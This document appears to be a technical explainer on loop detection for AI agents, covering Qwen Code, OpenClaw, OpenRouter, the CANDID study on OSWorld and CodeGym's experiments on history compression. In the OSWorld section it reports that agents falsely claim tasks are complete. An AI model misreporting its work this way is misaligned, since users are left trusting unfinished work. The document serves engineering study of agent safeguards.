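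This protected interactive users first, but unattended runs needed the guard more because nobody is there to interrupt a loop while the bill grows. At wenshao's request, he-yufeng moved the guard into the code that all modes share and lowered the threshold to five. In a new unattended test with a cap of 40, executions fell from 40 to 4 because the program stopped the fifth call before executing it.

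The argument for keeping this guard on while leaving the other checks optional was that five consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments can be identified exactly, whereas the other checks depend on a judgment about what counts as similar or unproductive. Those checks cover repeated text, repeated thoughts, excessive reading of files and what the developers call action stagnation. An earlier proposal by euxaristia, *feat(core): enhance loop detection with thought and action stagnation checks*, described stagnation as a series of different but equally unproductive actions. The maintainers closed that proposal because it changed 100 files at once, but checks of the same kinds were in the program by June 2026.

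Such checks are meant to detect stalls that counting identical calls cannot, but they are also more likely to stop an agent that is working properly. An agent asked to review a project, as Artem's was, may read dozens of files and change nothing, which is the pattern a rule against excessive reading is designed to catch.

The exact guard can also stop legitimate work. he-yufeng accepted that it would stop a task that required the same call five times in a row. OpenHands' demonstration with five ls commands would have ended one command short here too. The guard can also miss loops. In one of wenshao's tests of the first version, every response contained twelve identical calls and one different call. The program discarded the twelve and ran the other, which gave the model a result to respond to, so the loop continued until the test's cap even though the repeated command never ran.

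The project merged the always-on guard on June 14. The next day wenshao, who had asked for it to cover every mode, made it depend again on the same setting as the other checks. The guard had brought back interruptions for users who had never turned loop detection on, which the default was meant to prevent. Also, when it stopped an unattended run, the message told the user to disable loop detection with a setting that no longer affected the guard, and an unattended run has no dialog for disabling it another way.

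wenshao's change left the guard's logic and threshold alone. With the default settings, five identical calls now pass without a flag, and the endless repetition in the original bug report can happen again. Someone who leaves Qwen Code running unattended can turn detection on, but the single setting controls everything, so it is no longer possible to have the exact guard without the checks that are more prone to false positives.

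## OpenClaw and OpenRouter: what counts as the same call, and how to respond

Qwen Code's setting applies to every tool, but repeating a call can be a fault with one tool and normal with another. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands, sends messages and carries out scheduled work, exempts certain tools from its count of repeated calls. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lets developers define which calls count as the same for each tool.

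### OpenClaw's two designs

OpenClaw's documentation describes two loop detectors, an older one and a simpler one that is current. *Tool-loop detection* lists the older design's settings as retired and names a repair command that removes them. Copies of the older documentation remain online. One, *loop detection*, came with version 2026.5.7, so the older design was probably still in use in May 2026.

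OpenClaw's current guard compares each call's tool name and arguments with those of the previous call, and ignores the results. The third identical call in a row still runs, but OpenClaw adds a note to the result telling the model to change its approach. At the twentieth, OpenClaw refuses the call, ends the turn and asks the user to send a message to continue. A different call or new input from the user resets the count. If the model keeps calling a tool that isn't available, the guard counts by name alone, so changing the arguments doesn't reset the count.

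OpenClaw's older design kept the last 30 calls. It warned after ten repeats of a call and refused the call after twenty, but only if the results were identical too. A general limit of 30 applied to any pattern without progress. Separate detectors looked for alternation between two calls and for fruitless polling, which means repeatedly checking whether something has finished. All of this was off by default, whereas the current guard is on for every model. OpenClaw recommended the older design for smaller models and thought the strongest ones rarely needed it.

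A detector that compares results needs a rule for which differences matter. For shell commands, the older design compares the output, the exit code and whether the command timed out. It ignores the duration, process number, session and working directory that OpenClaw records alongside them. For sent messages, it ignores the message number and time, because otherwise an agent that sent the same message ten times would get ten different results. If a command's output includes a duration that changes between runs, the detector still treats each result as new. The current OpenHands detector has the same problem.

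The older design also has a guard that watches the first three calls after context compression and ends the run if all three have the same tool, arguments and result. It stays on unless the user explicitly turns loop detection off. A stricter threshold makes sense here because Chen and colleagues found that compression made loops more common in one small model. Under the current design, an agent that resumes its loop after compression gets a note at the third call and can continue until the twentieth.

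### A job that finishes at the 25th check

Suppose an agent starts a long job and repeatedly runs the same shell command, which waits a minute and prints the job's status. The first 24 runs print "running" and the 25th prints "done". The table shows what each design does when the output is only the status, and when it also includes the time of day.

| Design | "running" | "running", with the time |
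|---|---|---|
| Current guard | note at check 3, turn ends at check 20 | note at check 3, turn ends at check 20 |
| Current guard, if the tool is exempt | all 25 checks run | all 25 checks run |
| Older detectors, switched on | warning at about check 10, refusal at about check 20 | warning at about check 10, all 25 checks run |
| Older design, default settings | all 25 checks run, unless compression intervenes | all 25 checks run |

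The current guard blocks the 20th check before it runs, so the turn ends six minutes before the job does. If the user replies at once, the count restarts and the agent needs six more checks, with another note at the third. If nobody replies, the job finishes and the agent never reads the result.

To avoid this, OpenClaw's guard skips any tool marked as repeatable. These include OpenClaw's own tools for waiting, taking screenshots and polling background processes. Plugin developers can exempt a whole tool or only some of its actions. An agent that checked the job through OpenClaw's process tool would therefore make all 25 checks without receiving a note. The older design instead gave polling tools their own detector.

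Exempting a polling tool from loop detection also removes the protection when the agent is stuck polling. In a report on Google's developer forum, *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING" for completed background commands*, a user describes an agent that kept checking commands that had already ended. Several times in a session, it froze for five to ten minutes or more, until the user cancelled the check and pasted in the output by hand. OpenClaw's older list of polling tools included one called command_status, so its detector would have warned such an agent after ten identical answers, while a guard that exempts the tool would give no warning.

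The clock in the status message doesn't affect the current guard, which ignores results. The older detectors treat each result as new because the time changes. They still warn, because the warning depends only on the call, but they don't refuse the 20th check, so the agent finds out that the job is done. If the job had crashed and the status command kept printing "running" with a new time, the older detectors would also let the agent keep checking indefinitely.

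Compression can also end the healthy run early. If OpenClaw compresses the history after any of the first 21 checks, the next three checks all return "running" and the older guard aborts the run. A changing clock in the results prevents this too, because the guard aborts only when results match exactly.

The outcome also depends on how the agent waits. If it alternates between one shell command to wait and another to check, no call matches the one before it, so the current guard never fires, whether the job is healthy or dead.

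### Two thresholds in one detector

A detector can use both comparisons, each with its own threshold. The coding agent AtomCode (*atomcode-core 4.23.1*) refuses the third identical call if the first two returned the same output, and the sixth regardless of output. The higher limit is for commands such as a compiler check, where the order of the warnings or the timing can differ between runs. According to a comment in the code, the model could repeat such a command more than 30 times without this limit.

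In the polling example, AtomCode would refuse the third check, or the sixth if the message included the time. The developers considered five attempts enough for an agent waiting for a service to start, but a 25-minute job needs far more.

AtomCode clears its record whenever the agent successfully makes an edit that isn't already in the record. If the agent then reruns its tests, their count starts from zero, which protects the healthy coding run. But if an agent keeps changing a line and restoring it, each edit erases the other from the record, so AtomCode treats both as new every time and never refuses either.

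The matching is exact because an earlier detector in the same program, which matched similar calls, flagged a series of different commands on a remote machine. The developers removed that detector, and the current tests check that the series is not flagged.

### Sameness defined for each tool

By default, OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* treats two calls to a tool as the same when all their inputs match. The developer has to turn the feature on. The recommended settings record a repeat when the count reaches two, refuse the call at three and stop the run at six.

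The detector counts identical calls in a single response as one, because the model hasn't yet seen a result that might have changed its next call. Five identical ls commands in one response would therefore not trigger it, although they could trigger OpenHands' detector. Calling the same tool with different inputs resets that tool's count, but calling other tools in between does not.

The second rule fails on the coding run from the opening example if the tests have their own tool, because the edits between test runs don't reset that tool's count. If the first call counts as one, OpenRouter would refuse the third test run, the one that shows all the tests passing. The rule also misses an agent that alternates between two edits, because each edit changes the editing tool's inputs and resets its count.

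Developers can correct some of these errors with OpenRouter's loopKey setting, which lets them define what counts as the same call for each tool, instead of requiring all inputs to match.

| Tool | Problem with comparing all inputs | What to compare instead |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | "Cats" and " cats " count as different searches | the query in lower case, without outer spaces |
| Shell | asking for more detailed output makes the same command look new | the command and the folder where it runs |
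| Job status | every proper check counts as a repeat | nothing, because OpenRouter never counts this tool |

The default is too strict for the search and shell tools, where it can miss a loop. It can also miss one if the model puts a new timestamp or random value in each call. For the status tool, the default is too loose, because a proper status check has to repeat the same inputs. With the recommended settings, the agent in the polling example would get two results, then three refusals, and OpenRouter would stop the run at the sixth check. If the status tool were exempt, all 25 checks would run.

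The test tool is harder to fix. Its inputs are the same before and after an edit, so no choice of inputs to compare can distinguish a useful rerun from a useless one. The developer could exempt the tool, but it would then have no loop protection. Since loopKey can also be a function, the developer could instead have it return a code computed from the project's files, so that two test runs match only if the files have not changed. *Stop Going in Circles* similarly pairs each action with the state of the environment.

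The definition of "the same call" has to suit each tool. For example, if the key for the shell contained only the folder, OpenRouter would treat every command in that folder as the same call. If the function that produces the key fails, OpenRouter compares all the inputs instead and logs a warning.

### Five responses and their costs

OpenRouter offers five responses to a repeated call, and developers set a separate threshold for each. If the number of repeats reaches more than one threshold, the strongest of those responses takes effect. The table lists the responses from weakest to strongest, as OpenRouter ranks them.

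| Response | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a late flag |
|---|---|---|
| Record the repeat | a useless log entry | the developer learns of the loop later |
| Warn the model | the agent may abandon a sound approach | more wasted calls before the model gets the warning |
| Hand one turn to a stronger model | the price of that turn | more wasted turns by the cheaper model |
| Refuse the call | the agent loses a result that it needed | repeated effects, such as duplicate orders |
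| Stop the run | unfinished work, until someone resumes it | a larger bill |

A warning leaves the decision to the model. In the polling example, OpenClaw sends its warning along with the job's status at the third check, so the agent loses no information. But an agent that follows the warning would change an approach that was working, and might restart the job. Experiments on desktop agents have measured the effect of such written warnings.

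Handing a turn to a stronger model costs more but adds a second model's judgment. In one of OpenRouter's examples, a cheap model does the everyday work, a stronger one takes a single turn when the count reaches three, and refusals begin at five. The developer can limit how many turns the stronger model takes in a conversation, and the example sets the limit at two. For a status check, it makes sense to try the stronger model before refusing, because it may recognize that the agent is only waiting and check again. For a tool that places orders, refusal is safer even at a low count, because the stronger model could place the order again.

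Refusing a call prevents its effects but doesn't stop the model from making it again. *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, includes a 2025 case in which a developer used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash for an agent that put products in a shopping cart. When a user changed the quantity of a product, the model made the right call, got a valid answer and then made the same call again. The program began returning an error message that multiple calls with the same arguments were not allowed, but the model kept making the call.

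The developer saw this kind of looping in almost 70% of interactions from November 4, 2025, but that is one person's estimate for one application. The model may not have been the only cause, since another participant noted that a program that records the history incorrectly can produce the same behaviour. The case does show that refusing repeated calls should be combined with a limit that stops the run. The same participant advised against returning the error indefinitely, since it can become part of the loop. OpenRouter also warns developers who enable refusal without a stop, because a model could keep retrying the blocked call until some other limit ends the run. Researchers have tested whether refusals help on average in the CodeGym environments.

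OpenRouter can't refuse repeated text or repeated web searches on its own servers, because the model has already written the text and the searches have already run by the time it detects the repeat. The program instead uses the strongest response weaker than refusal that the developer has enabled.

How many repeats a developer can allow before stopping a run depends on the price of a call. The thread began with a developer whose program made 83 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a day, costing more than £400, or nearly £5 each. If every repeat cost that much, stopping at the sixth call would limit the loss to about £29, while stopping at the twentieth would allow about £96. For a status check that costs a fraction of a penny, the difference hardly matters, and the greater risk is stopping too early. OpenRouter therefore lets developers change the response for a single tool, for example to only record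 repeats of a harmless call.

A stop also does less harm if the run can continue afterwards. OpenRouter gives unfinished calls an error result so that the saved conversation remains usable, and OpenClaw prompts the user to send another message. OpenClaw resets its repeat count after a stop, so a stuck agent can make 19 more identical calls after each message. OpenRouter keeps its count and can stop a stuck agent again at the next repeat, but it would also stop an agent that was only waiting for its job to finish.

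## Desktop agents on OSWorld: rules for clicks, scrolling and typing

OpenRouter lets developers choose which of a tool's inputs to compare. With a desktop agent that works from screenshots, they have fewer inputs to choose from, because a click is only a position on the screen. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) presents a loop detector for such agents and tests it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in office programs, browsers and system settings on an Ubuntu desktop.

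CANDID controls three small models that people can run on their own hardware. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-8B are general models that read images, and OpenCUA-7B specialises in operating computers. Without CANDID, they complete 26% to 35% of the tasks. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) lists OSWorld scores from August 2026 of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.4% for people. CANDID's results therefore show how weak agents get stuck, and may not apply to the strongest ones.

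### When two clicks count as the same

A model chooses where to click by looking at a screenshot, and the coordinates it picks for the same target vary slightly. If it clicks a button at (612, 340) and later at (615, 338), it presses the same button twice, but a detector that requires identical arguments, like Gemini CLI's, counts two different calls. An agent could click an unresponsive button for the whole run without triggering the detector.

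CANDID gives each action a coarse signature consisting of the action's type, its position if it has one, and the text of the command. Two clicks match if their positions are within 80 of each other. Lee and Choi give no unit, but the agent's click commands normally use pixels. Kumar and colleagues instead round each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 50 pixels. Rounding is easy to compute, but it separates some nearby clicks. Clicks at x = 74 and x = 76 don't match because they round to 50 and 100, while clicks at x = 76 and x = 124 match because both round to 100.

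A tolerance also merges different controls. Suppose an agent has to tick three boxes spaced 30 pixels apart in a list. The first and third are only 60 pixels apart, so CANDID treats all three clicks as aimed at one target. Even clicks at the same position can have different effects, since an installer's "Next" button stays in place while the pages change.

Other desktop agents compare the screen as well. *OS-Symphony* (2026) flags a loop only if both the screenshots and the actions in the latest stretch of steps resemble those in an earlier stretch. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Loop Breaker" that reacts when the agent takes the same action twice with no visible change, or when the same screen appears three times in a row. Neither rule would flag an agent that clicks "Next" on several different pages. But both depend on deciding when two screenshots are the same,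 and a newly ticked box may change fewer pixels than the clock in the corner. CANDID's rules don't use the screen and are set to flag many possible loops, and a second stage decides which flags to act on.

### The five trigger rules

CANDID applies its rules to each action the model proposes, before executing it. In the main experiments, the window is the last five executed actions and the threshold is three, including the proposed action.

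| Rule | Flags the proposed action if |
|---|---|
| Same place | at least 2 of the last 5 actions have the same type and a position within 80 |
| Scrolling or waiting | at least 2 of the last 5 actions have the same type |
| Same text or keys | at least 2 of the last 5 actions typed the same text or pressed the same keys |
| Same response | the model's last two responses are identical and a recent action has the proposed type |
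| Cycle | the latest actions end in a repeating pattern of two to four actions |

Typed text must match exactly because one different letter can make a different command. Scrolls only have to match in action type, so an agent reading a long page triggers a flag at its third scroll, even if it has changed direction. An agent that ticks three neighbouring boxes triggers a flag at the third box. The agent in *How to disable loop detection?*, the Cursor report about a game, would also trigger a flag when it pressed the same arrow key for the third time.

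### A cycle of three clicks

Suppose an agent has to turn on slide numbers in a presentation. It opens a menu, chooses an entry and clicks OK in the dialog without ticking the box. The numbers don't appear, so it starts again.

| Step | Target | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | menu | (212, 64) |
| 2 | menu entry | (260, 330) |
| 3 | OK | (861, 604) |
| 4 | menu | (215, 61) |
| 5 | menu entry | (256, 335) |
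| 6 (proposed) | OK | (858, 607) |

All six positions differ, so exact matching finds no repeat. The same-place rule finds only one earlier click near OK, at step 3. It will never find two, because in a cycle of three clicks the second most recent earlier click on the same target is always six steps back, just outside the window. If the agent were alternating between two clicks, this rule would catch it on the fifth click.

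The cycle rule checks a longer window, the last eight executed actions plus the proposed one. It sorts clicks into areas whose size depends on the tolerance, so the six clicks become A, B, C, A, B, C. Lee and Choi don't specify how many rounds the rule needs. Nine actions can hold three rounds of a three-action cycle but only two of a four-action cycle, so two rounds are probably enough. If so, the rule flags the click at step 6.

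When a rule flags a click, CANDID's second stage asks the same model whether the click would continue a loop without progress. The model receives the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action. CANDID doesn't tell it which rule fired, so that the rule's evidence can't bias its answer. The model must describe what has visibly changed, report whether there is a loop, and recommend keeping or switching the strategy. The flag leads to recovery only if the model reports a loop or recommends a switch. Gemini CLI also asks a model about loops, but at intervals rather than in response to a rule.

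Here the slide numbers are still missing, so the model should recommend a switch. If each round of clicks had added a slide the user wanted, the same clicks would be productive repeats, and the model should let the agent continue.

This relies on the judgment of the model that got stuck. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how well models judge this. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs of web agents, partly for whether the agent had looped without making progress, and several models answered the same question. GPT-4o recognised over 96% of the repetitive runs. GPT-4o mini recognised 59% from the agent's actions and reasoning alone, but only 18.5% when it also saw a screenshot of the last page. When it reported repetition with the screenshot, it was right 92% of the time.

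If CANDID's models behave like GPT-4o mini, the second stage removes many false positives but also dismisses many real loops. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o mini is an older model and judged whole runs. Lee and Choi do not report how many flags their second stage rejected, so its contribution is unknown.

### Replacing the repeated action

Once the model has confirmed a loop, CANDID prompts it for four alternative actions from the same screen. For the Qwen models, it also raises the temperature, which makes their choices more varied. It then discards any alternatives that are malformed, mark the task as done, or repeat the blocked action. If several different actions remain, the model picks one. If only one remains, CANDID executes it, and if none remain, it executes the original action.

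When the blocked action is a click, the filter removes other clicks within 80 of its position. In the slide example, it would remove a second click on OK but keep a click on the unticked box. The description mentions only one blocked target, so the filter would apparently also keep a click on the menu, which restarts the cycle.

For actions without a position, the filter removes every candidate of the same type. In an example from Lee and Choi, Qwen3-VL-8B is installing Miniconda, a Python distribution, and has pressed Enter five times to page through the licence, which triggers the rule for repeated keys. The model confirms the loop, noting that the licence text is scrolling but the installation isn't progressing, and suggests typing "n" to skip the licence. Three of the four alternatives are key presses, so the filter removes them. The fourth types "n", and CANDID executes it.

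The example shows that the method can change what the agent does, but it is less clear that the agent was stuck. The text was still scrolling, so each press of Enter may have brought the agent closer to the end of the licence, and answering "no" to a licence usually ends an installation. Because the filter does not distinguish between keys as the detection rule does, it would also have removed a press of the space bar, which moves through text faster in many terminal programs.

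### Results on 361 tasks

The second part of CANDID checks for premature completion. When the model declares the task done, CANDID samples four more actions and accepts the declaration only if all the valid ones agree. Lee and Choi used measurements made before the main test, including the share of steps that repeated the preceding action, to choose which parts of CANDID each model would use.

The table gives the average success over five trials with a limit of 50 steps. A trial is one pass through all 361 tasks.

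| Model | Steps repeating the preceding action | Parts used | Without CANDID | With CANDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.12% | loop recovery | 32.82% | 34.84% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 29.79% | both | 35.31% | 38.80% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 7.09% | completion check | 27.21% | 31.05% |

OpenCUA-7B had the largest gain, 3.84 percentage points, without using loop recovery. Only Qwen3-VL-8B shows the effect of loop recovery alone. It gained 2.02 points, or about seven more tasks out of 361. The larger Qwen model gained 3.49 points from both parts together. With a limit of 100 steps, the three gains were 2.01, 4.26 and 4.54 points, in the order of the table.

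With the larger Qwen model, recovery started at 2,496 of 9,371 steps (26.6%) and changed the action in 1,426 of those cases (57.1%). In the other 1,070, the agent took its original action, as it is designed to do when no alternative passes the filter. The four alternatives were all different in 47.7% of cases, but in 83.9% they were all of the same type, such as four clicks or four key presses. If the agent is stuck pressing a key, four other key presses don't help CANDID break the loop.

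Tasks took about 10% longer with CANDID, at 396 seconds instead of 359. When Lee and Choi sampled several actions at every step, success fell to 23.48%, well below the model's result without intervention. So extra samples did not help by themselves, and the detector was useful for choosing when to take them.

### How the settings affected success

The next table shows Lee and Choi's results for Qwen3-VL-8B when they changed one setting at a time, again with a limit of 50 steps. The number after ± is the standard deviation across trials.

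| Setting | Success | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No CANDID | 32.82% ± 0.98 | 5 |
| Main setting (window 5, tolerance 80, threshold 3) | 34.84% ± 1.27 | 5 |
| Threshold 2 | 33.04% ± 1.03 | 3 |
| Threshold 4 | 34.85% ± 0.53 | 3 |
| Threshold 5 | 35.01% ± 1.24 | 3 |
| Tolerance 0 (exact coordinates) | 36.88% ± 0.44 | 3 |
| Tolerance 40 | 35.02% ± 1.28 | 3 |
| Tolerance 120 | 34.96% ± 0.67 | 3 |
| Window 3 | 36.05% ± 0.71 | 3 |
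| Window 7 | 35.94% ± 0.85 | 3 |

A threshold of two removed nearly all of the gain. Lee and Choi say the likely reason is that a very sensitive detector interrupts legitimate repetition. At that threshold, a second scroll within six steps triggers a flag. But the difference from the main setting is only 1.80 points, based on three trials of one setting and five of the other. The 95% confidence interval (Welch's t) runs from about −0.3 to 3.9 points, so the true difference could be zero.

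Exact coordinates produced the highest average, 2.04 points above the main setting. The same calculation gives a range of about 0.5 to 3.6 points for this difference. However, the best of eight alternative settings can easily look good by chance. There is also no steady trend, since a tolerance of 40 did hardly better than 80. The data support the weaker conclusion that exact coordinates did no worse than the main setting.

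This is surprising, because the tolerance is meant to catch repeated clicks that land a few pixels apart. Perhaps this model usually repeats its actions exactly when it is stuck, so the tolerance catches few additional loops and wrongly flags some clicks on neighbouring controls. Lee and Choi did not test this explanation.

The evidence that loop recovery helps at all is somewhat stronger. The range for the 2.02-point gain is about 0.3 to 3.7 points, and all nine settings had a higher average than the model without CANDID. Thresholds of four and five did as well as three, so waiting for one or two more repeats did not measurably reduce the gain. However, all the trials used the same model and tasks, and these ranges reflect only the variation between trials, so we can't tell from them whether another model would respond the same way.

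### Why written warnings did little

Lee and Choi also tried a simplified version of the Loop Breaker from VLAA-GUI. Before each action, the model reviews the recent steps. If it finds a loop, the program warns the agent in the next prompt, listing actions to avoid and telling it to change its approach.

The larger Qwen model repeated exactly the same action after 61.5% of these warnings. Small models struggle both to write useful advice and to turn it into a different action. In one case, the agent kept trying to turn on a switch, and the advice was just to turn on the switch.

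CANDID's request for alternatives contains similar advice about what to avoid and what to try, but the model gets four attempts and the program removes the repeats. If each attempt had an independent 61.5% chance of repeating the action, all four would repeat it only about 14% of the time. CANDID did worse than this estimate because the attempts aren't independent and the filter removes more than exact repeats. It still changed the action in 57.1% of cases, compared with at most 38.5% for the warnings.

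The experiments give good evidence that filtering changes more actions than written warnings do, and weaker evidence that it helps agents complete more tasks. The warnings raised the larger Qwen model's success rate from 35.31% to 36.98%, averaged over four trials. CANDID raised it to 38.80%, but that figure includes the completion check. With loop recovery alone, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.02 points, not much more than the 1.67 points the larger model gained from warnings.

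They also don't test the original Loop Breaker, which compares screens directly and was designed for larger models. When Han and colleagues removed it from an agent using Gemini 3 Flash, success fell from 63.14% to 58.90% with a limit of 50 steps. With 100 steps, it fell by only 1.82 points, perhaps because the agent then had time to recover without help. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which looped about half as often, removing it changed success by 0.04 points at 100 steps. Written instructions can therefore help a stronger model, mainly when it loops often and has a low step limit. Developers can also train a model to loop less, as Chen and colleagues did.

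### From loops to false claims of completion

With CANDID, an average of 116.6 of the larger Qwen model's runs per trial reached the 50-step limit, down from 135.0. But the number of runs that ended with a false claim of success rose from 97.4 to 105.2, even though this model also used the completion check. With loop recovery alone, Lee and Choi again found fewer loops and more false claims.

A model that can't tell when it is stuck may also be unable to tell when it has finished. For OpenCUA-7B with a limit of 100 steps, the completion check reduced false claims of completion from about 241 to 172 per trial but increased the number of runs that reached the limit from 19 to 65. Success still rose by 4.54 points, so the check prevented some mistakes, but many of the runs it kept going never finished the task.

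A false claim can be worse for the user than a loop, because a run that reaches its limit is visibly unfinished, while a false claim looks like a success until someone checks the work. A developer who counted only loops would see an improvement even if false claims had replaced them.

Loops make up a much smaller share of failures in stronger agents. Kumar and colleagues tested a system built on qwen3.7-plus that failed 71 of the 361 tasks. It claimed success in 64 of those failures, and only six runs reached the 100-step limit. The much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached that limit in 147 runs, so a loop detector would have had many more chances to help.

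### Judging flags by the final result

OSWorld checks whether the agent completed the task but doesn't record whether it was stuck at a particular step. Lee and Choi therefore used final success as a stand-in to assess the flags. The table covers the 192 tasks in which loop recovery started at least once.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery changed at least one action | 26 | 148 |
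| Recovery changed no action | 8 | 10 |

This analysis counts the 148 failed tasks with a changed action as false positives. Taken literally, that would mean only 15% of the interventions were correct. Intervening would even seem harmful, because 44% of the tasks without a changed action succeeded.

Neither conclusion follows. Recovery mostly starts in runs that are already in trouble, and the longer a run stays stuck, the more chances CANDID has to change an action. An agent may also escape a real loop and fail later for another reason, or complete a task even though a flag interrupted useful work. Lee and Choi warn against using these figures to judge whether individual decisions were correct. To measure the detector's false positives, people would have to label the flagged steps, much as Lù and colleagues' experts labelled whole runs.

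### Cycles that are too long or irregular

CANDID's detector looks for repetition within a few steps, and Lee and Choi acknowledge that it may miss longer or irregular cycles. Even a regular cycle of five different clicks goes undetected, because the cycle rule only covers cycles of up to four actions and the same-place rule requires three clicks on one target within six steps.

In three of the six runs that reached the step limit in the qwen3.7-plus system, Kumar and colleagues found the agent reopening the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps, switching among menus, macros and scripts in between. CANDID's rules cover at most the last eight actions, so they could not detect these repeated visits.

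Kumar and colleagues tried a longer-range rule, which flags a run if the same sequence of three actions occurs at least three times over more than 40 steps and no more than 8 of the last 20 actions are new. The rule agreed with their own reading on 12 of 15 long runs. It flagged legitimate repetitive work, such as formatting the cells of a table one at a time. It also missed agents that kept switching between different wrong approaches, because no sequence of actions recurred. They concluded that a detector for real use also needs a sign of progress, such as a completed milestone or a changed file.

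## CodeGym: which repeats go with failure

A desktop agent's screen can change for reasons unrelated to its task, so it is hard to tell whether an action achieved anything. When an agent calls tools and gets text back, a program can compare two results character by character. Chen and colleagues did this in CodeGym, a collection of programming problems turned into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Each task has its own tools, plus one for looking at the problem and one, called Done, for submitting an answer. The environment checks the answer, so every run ends in a clear success or failure. The main experiments used 300 tasks, with up to 30 turns per task.

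### The exact-repeat rule

At step t, the agent makes a call a(t) and receives an observation o(t). The signature combines the two:

x(t) = (κ(a(t)), o(t))

The function κ standardizes the call so that extra spaces and argument order don't matter. The observation must match exactly. A step t is a repeat if x(t) = x(i) for any earlier step i < t. A run with at least one repeat is a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

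In one task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It has a tool that finds the next unvisited server and another that marks a server as visited.

| Call | Result | Repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| search from row 3, column 0 | server at (3, 0) | no |
| several other useful calls | various | no |
| search from row 3, column 0 | server at (3, 0) | yes |
| search from row 3, column 0 | server at (3, 0) | yes |
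| later: mark (3, 0) as visited | – | no |

The search will return the same server until the agent marks it, so the second and third searches are useless. The rule catches the second search despite the work in between. OpenHands, with its threshold of four, would flag none of these searches. Once the agent has marked the server, the same search should return a different one, which would make it a productive repeat.

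The rule can still be wrong about whether a call was useful. If a tool moved a marker one square to the right and always answered "ok", the rule would count four out of five useful moves as repeats. The label also covers very different runs, since one repeat is enough for a run to count as looping. With a compressed history, Qwen3-8B, the small open model used in most of the experiments, averaged 6.5 repeats per looping run. Those runs had an average of 10.5 more actions than its runs without a loop.

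### Loops after compression

The next table shows how Qwen3-8B's results changed with the amount of history it could read.

| History | Loop rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| summarised above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| summarised above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| older messages deleted above 4,096 tokens | 65.3% | 18.0% |

Summarising above 4,096 tokens also raised the loop rate of the larger Qwen3-32B, from 26.0% to 38.5%. It made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which looped in about 44% of runs either way.

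Chen and colleagues first compared all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs with a complete history to its runs with compression, and found 2.9 times as many loops in the compressed runs. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because only long runs trigger compression and long runs have more chances to loop. On the same 139 tasks, the rate rose from 33.1% with a complete history to 61.9% with compression, a factor of 1.9.

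Compression is normal in practice. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that continue from a compressed history, where each new summary builds on the last. But the CodeGym experiments compressed the history unusually early, after 1,400 tokens for the Gemini models, so that compression would happen within short tasks. We therefore can't use the loop rates to estimate how often those products loop.

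To find out why compression leads to loops, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories, each ending just before the agent chose an action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the latest completed call and one without it, and had Qwen3-8B choose the next action eight times from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of cases with the record and 48.8% without it. Since nothing else differed, the missing record must have caused the increase.

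A short record prevents repeats almost as well as a full one. In a separate test at 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of cases with the full record, 17.6% with a one-line note of the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither. A note saying the agent had only planned the call had no effect.

Keeping the record doesn't prevent every loop. With compression, 25.2% of runs repeated a call the model could still read verbatim, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that had already been summarised. The first figure is close to the loop rate with a complete history, so most of the additional loops come from summarised calls. But asking for a list of past actions in the summary didn't help, and one such format had a loop rate of 62.7%. In the tests above, the researchers controlled the record, but in a real run the model writes the summary and may leave calls out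 or ignore the list later.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, also isolated the effect of compression, using AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through tool calls. At 590 points where the program compressed the history, they restored the apps to the same state, gave the agent either the latest steps in full or the new summary, and let it take up to five actions. With the summary, the first action produced about 11 more errors per 100 attempts. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by 3 per 100 at the first action and by more at the second, and stayed higher after that.

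This count ignores call results, so it includes productive repeats. Some repetition is also a sensible response to compression, because an AppWorld agent that has lost information can look it up again. Repetition does much more harm when the agent has few actions left. In a case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), the history contained the answer to a search task next to fabricated spam. Nine compressed versions dropped the answer, and three kept it only as spam. The agent reran general searches until it had used its three remaining actions, sometimes just as the real source appeared.

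Newer models also repeat themselves more when a program compresses their history. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions about files, databases and web pages. The program replaced the history with a short working memory after every step. This raised the share of runs with an identical repeated action by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for GPT-6 Astra.

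The models repeated calls for different reasons. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 together, 81% of repeats rechecked a result that was still in memory. In one run, GPT-5.5 had recorded its answer by the ninth call and then used about 300 more actions to verify it. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, only 14% of repeats were such rechecks, and most repeats were attempts to recover information no longer in memory. A better summary could help these two models but would do little for a model that rechecks results it can already see.

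Better summaries help in some settings. Min and colleagues rewrote the summary instructions, using their paired runs to see which summaries led to fewer errors and repeats. With the model MiniMax-M3, success on AppWorld rose from 71.4% with OpenClaw's instructions to 77.1% with the rewritten ones. Without compression, it was 85.7%.

### Does a loop predict failure?

Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 34.3% of 300 runs with history compression. That rate and the earlier failure rates (47.6% with a loop and 11.7% without) give the following table, rounded to whole runs.

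| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 49 | 54 | 103 |
| No loop | 23 | 174 | 197 |
| Total | 72 | 228 | 300 |

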